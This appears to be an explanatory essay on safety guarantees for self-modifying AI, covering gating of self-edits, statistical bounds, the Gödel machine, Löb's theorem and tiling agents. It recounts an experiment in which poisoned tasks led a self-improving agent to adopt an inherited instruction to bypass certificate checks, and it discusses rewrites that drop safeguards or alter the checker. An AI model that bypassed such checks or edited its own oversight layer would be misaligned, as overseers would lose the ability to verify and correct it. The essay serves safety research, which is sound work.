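# Can Mathematical Safety Guarantees Be Given for AI Systems That Modify Themselves?

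## What would a mathematical guarantee for a self-modifying AI say?

A self-modifying AI is a system that makes lasting changes to itself, or causes others to make them. It may change its program code, its written instructions (prompts), the tools it can call, the numerical weights it acquired in training, or the procedure by which it learns. The resulting system is its successor. If successors design better successors of their own, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". This remained speculation for half a century, but AI companies are now pursuing it, which raises the question of whether anyone can prove anything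 about the outcome.

A mathematical guarantee for a self-modifying AI has three parts: a property that the system's changes should have, the assumptions under which the guarantee holds, and the strength of the guarantee. For example, a guarantee might be that if the test tasks are a random sample of the work the system will later do, the probability that it ever adopts a change that makes it worse at this work is at most 5 per cent. The property is "no worse at this work", the assumption is that the sample is random, and the strength is a probability that covers the system's whole life. If a company announced only the 5 per cent, outsiders could not check the claim because they would not know the property or the assumption.

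### The self-modification loop

Suppose a coding agent uses a language model with fixed weights to repair software on its own. The agent is allowed to edit its harness, which consists of the prompts, code, tools and memory that the model works with. It keeps failing on large projects because the tool that runs the tests returns only the first 200 lines of output, and the error messages come at the end.

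The agent reads the record of its failures and proposes an edit to the harness so that it passes on the last 200 lines instead. The current harness is the incumbent, and the edited copy is the candidate. A gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, first inspects the text of the edit without running it, then runs both versions on the same tasks. If the candidate passes, it goes through staged testing in an isolated sandbox, then on copies of real jobs whose results nobody uses, then on a small share of real jobs, and finally on all of them, at which point it becomes the new incumbent. Monitoring continues, and if failures or forbidden actions become more frequent, a rollback restores the earlier version and its saved state. The rollback cannot unsend an email that the agent sent in the meantime.

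Working systems follow a similar process. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide it into diagnosing a limitation, generating a revision, evaluating it and implementing it. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a two-step gate for a robot. The first step is a static check of the proposed text, and the second is a paired comparison on validation tasks with a safety condition attached. The builders fixed every safety condition before the runs they used it to judge. If they had chosen the conditions afterwards, they could have picked, even unintentionally, the ones that the candidate happened to meet.

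For the same reason, the agent must not be able to change the system that checks it. This protected layer includes the gate, the test data, the record of how much error the gate has already risked, and the rollback mechanism. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) explicitly specifies this protection for cases where the candidate is itself a new checking procedure. It also identifies a subtler danger. If one learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, a single wrong prediction can corrupt both decisions.

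An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, which Pu and colleagues recount, shows how a bad change can persist after its cause is gone. The experimenters attacked Hyperagents, a system in which a meta-agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own improvement procedure. They planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which fail the normal check that a web server is what it claims to be. The meta-agent then wrote a standing instruction to bypass the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had never seen, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks. A gate based only on task scores has no basis for rejecting such an instruction.

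How much a gate can examine depends on what the change affects. An edit to a prompt or a tool is a few lines of text that a program or a person can compare with the old version. A change to the weights affects a huge array of numbers that nobody can review by reading, so the evidence comes mostly from the model's behaviour. Pu and colleagues cite findings that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. A change to the learning procedure is even harder to examine, because its effects appear only in the systems that the procedure later produces. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* therefore counts a revised procedure as better only if, from the same starting point and with the same budget, it produces a system that performs better on tasks that are new to the procedure. A change may also make old safeguards unsuitable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in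 Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of an updated robot controller that exceeds the assumptions behind its safety guard.

### Safe and better, sound and complete

A change is safe if the successor still satisfies some constraint, such as never deleting files outside the project it is working on, and an improvement if the successor does its work better. Neither implies the other. The certificate instruction may well have helped on the poisoned tasks, and an edit that makes the coding agent refuse every job would keep it from deleting anything.

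A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects a change that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The difficulty is getting enough of both. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats self-improvement as a gated loop that should come with guarantees of reliability and progress. It finds that the two guarantees cannot hold uniformly when the space of possible changes is unbounded, but that designers can recover them when the space is bounded.

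A false acceptance occurs when an unsound gate lets a bad change through. The term needs to name the property each time, because the consequences differ. A false acceptance with respect to improvement makes the coding agent a little slower or less accurate until somebody notices, while one with respect to safety may lead to the loss of a customer's database.

### What a proof establishes, and what a test does

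A formal proof system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived by a rule from earlier lines. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A statement is provable if a proof ends with it. A provable statement can still be false if the system has false axioms, and some true statements are unprovable in every consistent system that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list.

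For the coding agent, a proof might establish that the edited tool writes only inside the project folder for every possible input, including inputs no tester would think of. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the tool. If that description leaves out a feature of the operating system, the tool may still delete files outside the folder even though the theorem is true.

A hypothesis test works from samples. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both attempt 200 tasks. They get the same result on 180, and on the other 20 exactly one of them succeeds. The candidate wins 15 of those 20. The test assumes that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so it has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning each of the 20. Under that assumption, it would win 15 or more at most about 2.1 per cent of the time. If the gate's rule, fixed in advance, is to accept the candidate when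 this figure is below 5 per cent, the gate accepts it. With 14 wins, the figure would have been 5.8 per cent, and the gate would have rejected it.

The 5 per cent limits how often the gate accepts a candidate that is no better, and is not the probability that this particular candidate is bad. The limit also depends on the tasks being independent of one another and resembling the agent's real work. The strict threshold reduces completeness, because a candidate that would truly win 60 per cent of such contests reaches 15 out of 20 only about one time in eight.

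### The kinds of guarantee, from strongest to weakest

The table orders the kinds by the strength of their conclusions, with the coding agent as the example.

| Kind of guarantee | What it could state | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for all behaviour | Whatever the input, the edited tool never writes outside the project folder | The running code matches the code in the proof; language and hardware work as specified |
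| Proof conditional on a model of the world | The agent never leaves a customer's server without a working backup | The mathematical description of the server is accurate |
| Probability bound over the whole series of changes | With probability at least 95 per cent, the agent never adopts an edit that lowers its success rate | The test tasks represent later work, and the gate keeps to the rules of the test |
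| Bound on the share of bad changes | On average, at most 5 per cent of the adopted edits lower the success rate | As for the bound over the whole series |
| Test score with no bound | The candidate solved 160 of 200 tasks, the incumbent 150 | Nothing, and nothing follows about other tasks |

Most of the ambitious work relies on proofs that depend on a model of the world. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved from its axioms that the rewrite was useful. *Who Improves the Robot?* discusses a safety result for updates to a robot's model and controller. The result holds only as long as an accurate model remains among the candidates, and it covers updates of a specified form, not arbitrary revisions of the improvement procedure.

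The two statistical bounds differ a great deal in practice. Let V be the number of false acceptances and R the number of changes adopted. A bound over the whole series limits the probability that V is ever 1 or more, and this limit is the error budget. The weaker bound limits the average of V divided by R (counted as zero if R is zero). Because that ratio is zero when there are no false acceptances and never exceeds 1, a 5 per cent limit on the probability of any false acceptance also limits the average share to 5 per cent. A 5 per cent limit on the average share does not limit the probability of a false acceptance to 5 per cent, and an agent that adopts 100 changes under it may routinely adopt five bad ones. That may be acceptable for speed or accuracy, where the 95 good changes can outweigh the five bad ones, but it is hard to defend for a safety property, where one bad change can do irreparable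 harm.

A guarantee can rank high in the table and still have little value. An unconditional proof about a folder covers very little of what people fear from a self-improving AI, so a modest probability bound on a property more relevant to those fears could be more valuable.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its language model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still choose the goals, and no system yet designs its successor alone. An automated Claude reviewer also acts as a kind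 of gate, reading each proposed change before it is merged. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, which in the table's terms is a test score with no bound.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic in August, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The share had been under 1 per cent in February, and Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude models did the grading, so the figure is partly a self-assessment.

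METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such gains come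 from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and may not carry over to the rest of research. The objection is also relevant to automatic gates, which can only test for what a machine can check.

Nobody has settled how to respond to numbers like these. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with an $875,000 grant, on the grounds that there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. The programme aims to develop risk thresholds that developers can act on, procedures for monitoring and escalation, and guidance for managing the risks. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in the programme's series on thresholds and safety guarantees, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations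 call for stronger safeguards.

Conitzer doubts that the field is ready to answer this question. At an event in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The conditions in its spreadsheet ranged from fixing cybersecurity holes, to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with human good, to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different futures in mind: a stronger version of today's software, machines that act in the physical world for reasons people can follow, or machines whose concepts humans cannot grasp.

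Conitzer also models the decision to start as a game between two parties. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both. If the damages add up, a party that starts changes its own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If r is below 1/2, both gain when both start. If r is between 1/2 and 1, each still has reason to start, though both would be better off if neither did, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is above 1, even a selfish party loses by starting. If a second start adds no further danger, there are two stable outcomes at r = 3/2. Either neither party starts, or both do because each would face the same risk even if it didn't start.

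In this calculation, a guarantee would be an upper limit on r. Conitzer thinks that nobody understands the risks well enough to supply one, and that until somebody does, "it is impossible to assert that RSI is safe". This seems right for guarantees that cover the whole course of self-improvement, because people who cannot agree on what might happen cannot write down the property to be proved. The argument is much weaker against guarantees about narrow properties of single changes, such as which folder a tool may write to, which engineers can already state exactly.

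## Can an AI prove that its own rewrite is safe?

The Gödel machine, the most ambitious proposal for provable self-modification, has the AI write the proofs itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed it to accept a rewrite only with a proof. The machine may even rewrite the part that checks for proofs, but that change also needs a proof. Schmidhuber took the idea from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about itself.

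### How the Gödel machine works

The machine begins with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the outside world and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine's own future, starting from axioms that the designers write down. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next. Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine's outputs, for example by naming a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. Other axioms set out the rewards and costs of events, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of the memory, which include the machine's own code. (This is not circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.)

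The remaining axioms define the utility function, the quantity that the machine should make as large as possible. A typical choice is the expected total reward from the present step t to the last step T of the machine's life, given the state s of the machine and the state Env of its environment:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof. It can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what it has just read in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can never get in. It then tests whether the proof has arrived at a target theorem, a statement of the form

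u(switch to the replacement at time t₁) > u(keep running the present program at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the line and switching take time. If enough time is left, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to the replacement, which may then overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of every better replacement that the present program would find later, because that program would keep searching. Suppose that switching to a replacement A would give the machine a total reward of 90 over the rest of its life. If the machine would otherwise find a replacement B within the hour and end up with 100, the target theorem for A is false, and a machine with true axioms will never prove it. If A would instead find B sooner and bring the total to 105, the theorem is true.

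Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes this test globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and proof searcher. A far better program may exist that this searcher would never have reached, and the theorem does not cover it. Schmidhuber also offers a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself once it proves that the change will not make things worse.

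### What the optimality theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. A guarantee about the real world also requires the axioms to be true. An axiom may state that a server keeps its backups for thirty days when it actually deletes them after seven. This error creates no contradiction, and the machine may use the axiom to prove that overwriting an old database is harmless. Real chips also make errors, which the hardware axioms may leave out. Schmidhuber accepts this point and suggests that a realistic machine would work with statements that are true with a certain probability.

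Safety is missing too, unless the designers put it into the utility function. Schmidhuber describes this function as "arbitrary" and "user-defined" in a later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007). A coding agent rewarded only for the number of bugs it fixes gains nothing by protecting the customer's data, so the provably best rewrite may drop a precaution that slows it down. The machine may even replace its utility function if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. If a task rewards endless repetition of one simple action, the best rewrite may delete the proof searcher, and the machine could then no longer check further rewrites.

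The machine may also never find a proof. It must skip any useful rewrite whose usefulness can't be proved from its axioms. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and it gives long programs a much smaller share of its time than short ones. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant times as long as the best of these programs would need by itself, but the constant is one divided by that program's initial probability. In a language with 16 instructions, a program 25 instructions long has a probability of 16⁻²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The machine might install a faster searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

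Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The *Darwin Godel Machine* of 2025, a coding agent named after it, tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving anything about them.

Schmidhuber was often asked what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He replied that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful, with all later rewrites taken into account. This is correct, but it moves the whole difficulty into the first proof, which has to cover the behavior of every later version, including versions much more capable than the one searching for the proof.

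### Reasoning about a cleverer successor

Chess shows why such a proof cannot rely on predicting every action of the rewritten AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that if they had been able to predict its every move, they could have played as well themselves. Yet they had good reason to believe that it would try to win, and they could expect it to succeed. The entry *Vingean reflection* attributes their confidence to their knowledge of how it searched through the possible continuations of a game.

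An AI that designs a successor smarter than itself cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, just as human programmers cannot for an AI smarter than they are. If it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. Researchers call reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had the same problem when he tried to imagine minds greater than human ones. Some formal models of AI avoid the problem by assuming that all future versions of the agent will choose well. An agent that treats its future versions as part of the world has to establish for itself that they will choose well.

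In a paper introduced in *New report* (2015) by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, does not respect the restriction. The work they review uses formal proofs, in which a variable can stand for an unknown action. An incumbent can try to prove that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe. It does not have to prove that the successor will take a particular action, such as moving file 17, and that this action is safe. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a rule for the mathematics, under which what the successor perceives, thinks and does may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is".

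An AI that cannot predict its successor's decisions has to rely on how the successor makes them. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess program that reasons about itself. The program cannot predict what it will conclude after another minute of thought, but it would not spend that minute thinking if it expected its thoughts to aim at losing. If the successor uses proofs to make decisions, the original AI has to rely on those proofs, and a theorem from the 1950s severely limits how far it can rely on them.

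### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that can do ordinary arithmetic. One can code each proof in T as a number, so T can express statements about what T proves. Let □φ be the statement "there is a proof of φ in T". Then □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ". Anyone who believes the axioms of T will accept this for every φ. Martin Löb worked out when T itself can prove it, while studying a puzzle that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ, so T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only when it already has a proof of φ.

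The argument needs three facts about provability, known as the Löb conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (Given a proof, T can verify that it is one.)
2. T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). (A proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ together make a proof of χ.)
3. T proves □φ → □□φ. (T can prove the first fact about itself.)

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. The lemma gives a sentence ψ that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves every line of this table.

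| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Line 1 from left to right, with condition 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 2, with condition 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 3, with condition 2 again |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7, with line 1 from right to left |
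| 9 | □ψ | Line 8, with condition 1 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

Lines 2 to 6 show that if T proves ψ, it also proves φ. The supposition enters only at line 7, which uses it to get from "T proves φ" to φ. Line 7 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and φ follows. The derivation doesn't depend on what φ is about or whether it is true, so if T proved □φ → φ for some false φ, it would also prove φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statement □φ → φ then means that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

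### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent can approve successors built on its own principles. They called agents that do so tiling agents because each successor repeats the same pattern, including the same goals, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that a coding agent acts only on proof. It carries out an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, in the sense that it will not destroy a customer's data. The agent has designed a successor that looks for useful actions in a cleverer way but obeys the same rule, with the same system T. Since it cannot foresee what the successor will do, it tries to prove the successor safe in general:

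1. For every action a, if the successor does a, then T proves that a is safe.
2. For every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. Therefore, for every action a, if the successor does a, then a is safe.

The incumbent can prove the first step by reading the successor's code and checking that it takes an action only if its proof checker accepts a proof that the action is safe. The third step follows from the other two by elementary logic. The second step is the problem, because it is Löb's □φ → φ with "a is safe" in place of φ. T can prove it for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. To prove it for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including deleting the customer's entire database.

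The incumbent therefore has to reject the successor, even if nothing is wrong with it. It would have to reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason. If continuing to run unchanged counts as being succeeded by a copy, the incumbent cannot justify that either.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived the obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities and always has a fallback, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which need not be fully trusted, proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the action only if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. Its designers, who believe what T proves, can easily see that the agent will do at least as well as the fallback, because it takes either the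 fallback or an action that T proves is at least as good.

The agent cannot repeat this argument for a successor of the same design. For every action, it would need T to prove that if T proves the action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so doing nothing would provably be the worst policy.

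The designers can't solve the problem by adding the missing statement as an axiom. A system with the axiom that everything it proves is true is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, and so it proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that must press a button eventually but can do so at any time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later successor will, so waiting does no harm. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

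### Weaker with every generation

The incumbent can complete its argument if the successor proves its actions safe in a different system, T′. The second step then becomes "if T′ proves that a is safe, then a is safe", and Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving this statement.

But T′ has to be weaker than T. Suppose T proves that deleting the database is unsafe, as any useful system should. T can then use the new second step to prove that T′ does not prove the deletion safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T has proved that T′ is consistent. If T′ contained all the axioms of T, T would also have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent system.

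Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement of this kind, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. (All these systems are consistent under an assumption that mathematicians commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent.) An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

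Designers can start the agent at a higher level, but the number of levels is still finite. An agent that rewrites itself ten times a day uses up a thousand levels in a hundred days. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one system does not help much. An agent with the combined system can approve a successor at any level, but it has to choose one, and a successor at level one million has a million rewrites left.

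ZFC is more than enough for reasoning about software, so the agent at the bottom of the ladder may be far better than the first one at its work and at finding proofs. It lacks only the axioms needed to justify a successor. But every rewrite that the agent justifies in this way uses up a level, however trivial the rewrite is.

Fallenstein and Soares consider the arrangement unsatisfactory and point to an endless sequence of systems that works for statements of a restricted form. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one kind of environment in which certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves.

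### The obstacle inside the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. If it does not switch, it remains a Gödel machine and can still make any rewrite that it later proves useful. To show that switching is better, it has to prove something about what this later self would do, but it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the later self might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action to be strictly better than staying as it is.

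In some cases, a machine can prove that a rewrite is an improvement without assuming anything about its later selves. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the greatest possible reward, while the machine's present program is still in a long, unrewarded set-up phase. A replacement that only presses the lever earns the maximum at every step from the switch onwards. Staying with the present program loses the reward of at least one step, whatever the machine does afterwards.

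Schmidhuber's other example of an easy proof is less successful. It is meant to show that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the negligible time the change takes. But finding proofs sooner is an advantage only if the rewrites they justify are good, and to show this the machine needs the statement that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

The examples don't contradict the optimality theorem, which applies only to switches the machine has found a proof for. But they suggest that the machine will find such proofs mainly for successors whose behavior is simple enough to predict, like the lever-presser, and seldom for successors that are better at reasoning.

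### What exactly does the obstacle block?

The obstacle stops an incumbent that reasons in T from making one inference, that a successor is safe because it acts only on proofs in T. If T's axioms are true, a gate that relies on proofs in T is still sound, meaning that it approves only safe successors. It is less complete, however, because it rejects safe successors whose only evidence of safety is that they reason as strongly as the incumbent.

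An incumbent can still prove things about particular changes. For example, it can prove that an edited tool writes only inside the project folder, because the proof deals with the tool's code and does not depend on whether the theorems of T are true. It can do the same for a successor that runs a mechanical test before every action. If the successor compares each file path with the name of the project folder before it writes, the incumbent can prove that the comparison works, however the successor chose the file. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposed in 2026 that every modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof of this kind, and argued that this would let engineers prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

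Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, if an agent's fridge is empty at 8:00 pm and the shops close at 8:30, the agent can prove that it should leave now and work out the route later.

A mechanical test is available only for properties that a program can settle by computation, such as whether a file is in a folder. A program can't settle whether an action will harm anyone in the next ten years, so the current system would have to rely on its successor's judgement about that. Rice's theorem puts separate limits on what mechanical tests can decide about programs.

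AI systems do not base their actions on formal proofs, which is a fair objection to this model. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to do so entirely, but defended the model as the best one available for abstract reasoning about a successor. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic at least when it needs very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. They also doubt that giving up proofs solves the problem. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements in order to avoid the obstacle, but it failed on almost the same button paradox. The failure of one design does not show that every probabilistic method must fail. The theorem applies only to proof systems, so it gives no reason to expect that a coding agent whose gate compares test scores will run out of permissible rewrites.

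The obstacle also depends on who approves the successor. Engineers who believe that the axioms of T are true can accept the missing step and approve the successor. Similarly, a fixed gate can reason in T₁ while every version of the agent acts on proofs in T₀. The gate can approve any number of versions with no loss of strength because it never has to approve its own replacement. The descent from level to level begins only when each successor takes over approving the next.

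## Can a system trust a successor without proving it sound?

If an AI approves its successors by proof and moves down the ladder from T₇ to T₀, it loses a level of strength with every rewrite. Since 2013, researchers have looked for ways to avoid this loss. Some changed the proof system, and others replaced proofs with probabilities. Most recently, researchers have asked whether an agent would want to change itself at all.

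### Endless lines of agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle and offered two constructions to get around it in the same paper. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proof system falls below a strength fixed at the start.

The descending construction replaces the ladder with an infinite sequence of systems in which U₀ trusts U₁, U₁ trusts U₂, and so on. Unconditional trust would lead to a contradiction, so each system trusts the next only under a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each system Uₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic and the axioms "if ψ(n), then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true". A computer can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so an agent that reasons in U₀ can check ψ(0), conclude that U₁ is reliable, and approve a successor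 that reasons in U₁.

If ZFC is consistent, so are all these systems, but each of them proves a false theorem. By an argument like Gödel's, each proves that ψ fails somewhere, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. This can lead an agent to choose a bad plan. The agent in the button paradox, for example, has to press a button eventually. It can prove that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will end, so it can also prove that waiting for the search to end and then pressing the button is a good plan. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the agent never presses the button.

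The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single system P for every generation. P has an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and extra axioms, which state that if κ is above 0 and P proves a statement about κ, then that statement holds for κ − 1. These axioms are true whatever κ is, because they hold trivially for κ = 0, and their truth for each higher value follows from their truth for the value one lower.

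Suppose that a coding agent acts only when P proves that the action keeps a customer's data safe for the next κ steps, and that its successor uses the same system and the same rule. From the successor's proofs, the agent can infer that the data will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Counting the handover itself, that makes κ safe steps, so the agent can approve the successor. An engineer who knows that the theorems of P hold for every value of κ can conclude that the data will be safe forever, but the agent can prove only that it will be safe for κ steps. The method also fails for goals that do not divide into steps, such as pressing the button eventually, because the axioms don't let the agent infer anything from the successor's proofs when κ is 0.

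Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were not satisfied with their methods either. They said the methods avoid the obstacle by technical means and only partly resolve the underlying puzzles about coherent reasoning.

### Assertible instead of true

The mathematician Nik Weaver found the two constructions clever but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor", which was probably unavoidable. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, also showed that a proof-based machine has a problem even before it builds a successor. Suppose the coding agent has an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in the agent's own system S, and the assistant reports a proof that an edit is safe. The agent may know that the report is correct, but Löb's theorem prevents it from inferring that the edit is safe. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows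 the check will succeed.

One could patch this by letting "S proves that the edit is safe" permit whatever "the edit is safe" permits. (James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) similarly restores self-trust in a toy problem with a small change.) The patch is too weak, because an agent may be able to prove that for every number n, S proves that file n will survive, and still be unable to prove that all the files will survive. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can always close this gap.

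Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms let a reasoner go from A to "A is assertible" but not back. They are used with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The sentence L, "this sentence is not assertible", shows that both restrictions are necessary. If L holds, then L is assertible by the axioms and not assertible by its own content, so L is false. If the reasoner could also go from "L is assertible" to L, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible, which is what L states, so L would be true as well.

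Adding the predicate to S gives a larger system, S□, which proves that every one of its own theorems is assertible. Weaver adds the box rule, under which "A is assertible" licenses any action that A licenses. The agent can now act on its assistant's report and on the proof about the files. If the axioms of S are true, S□ never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this, because if S is consistent but includes the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

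The designers extend trust through the box rule, but the agent gains no knowledge of its own reliability. Weaver observes that one can always interpret S□ by calling every sentence assertible, so S□ can't prove that any particular sentence is not assertible. The agent therefore can't rule out that "deleting the database is safe" is assertible, in which case the box rule would let it go ahead. The designers can rule out such errors, at least for arithmetic, because they believe the axioms of S and have read Weaver's theorem.

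Delegation is harder, because the agent must approve every action its successor might license without seeing any of them. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the second agent think but not act, which makes it the assistant again. If it must act, Weaver requires each agent to prove only that success is assertibly assertibly … assertible, with κ₁ repetitions for the first agent, κ₂ for the second and so on, where each number is one more than the next. The second agent's standard then looks slightly stricter than the first's, so the first can approve it. Nobody assigns the numbers values, because ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has a more conventional solution.

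### Nearly accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues constructed an assignment P of probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. It obeys a reflection principle:

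if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

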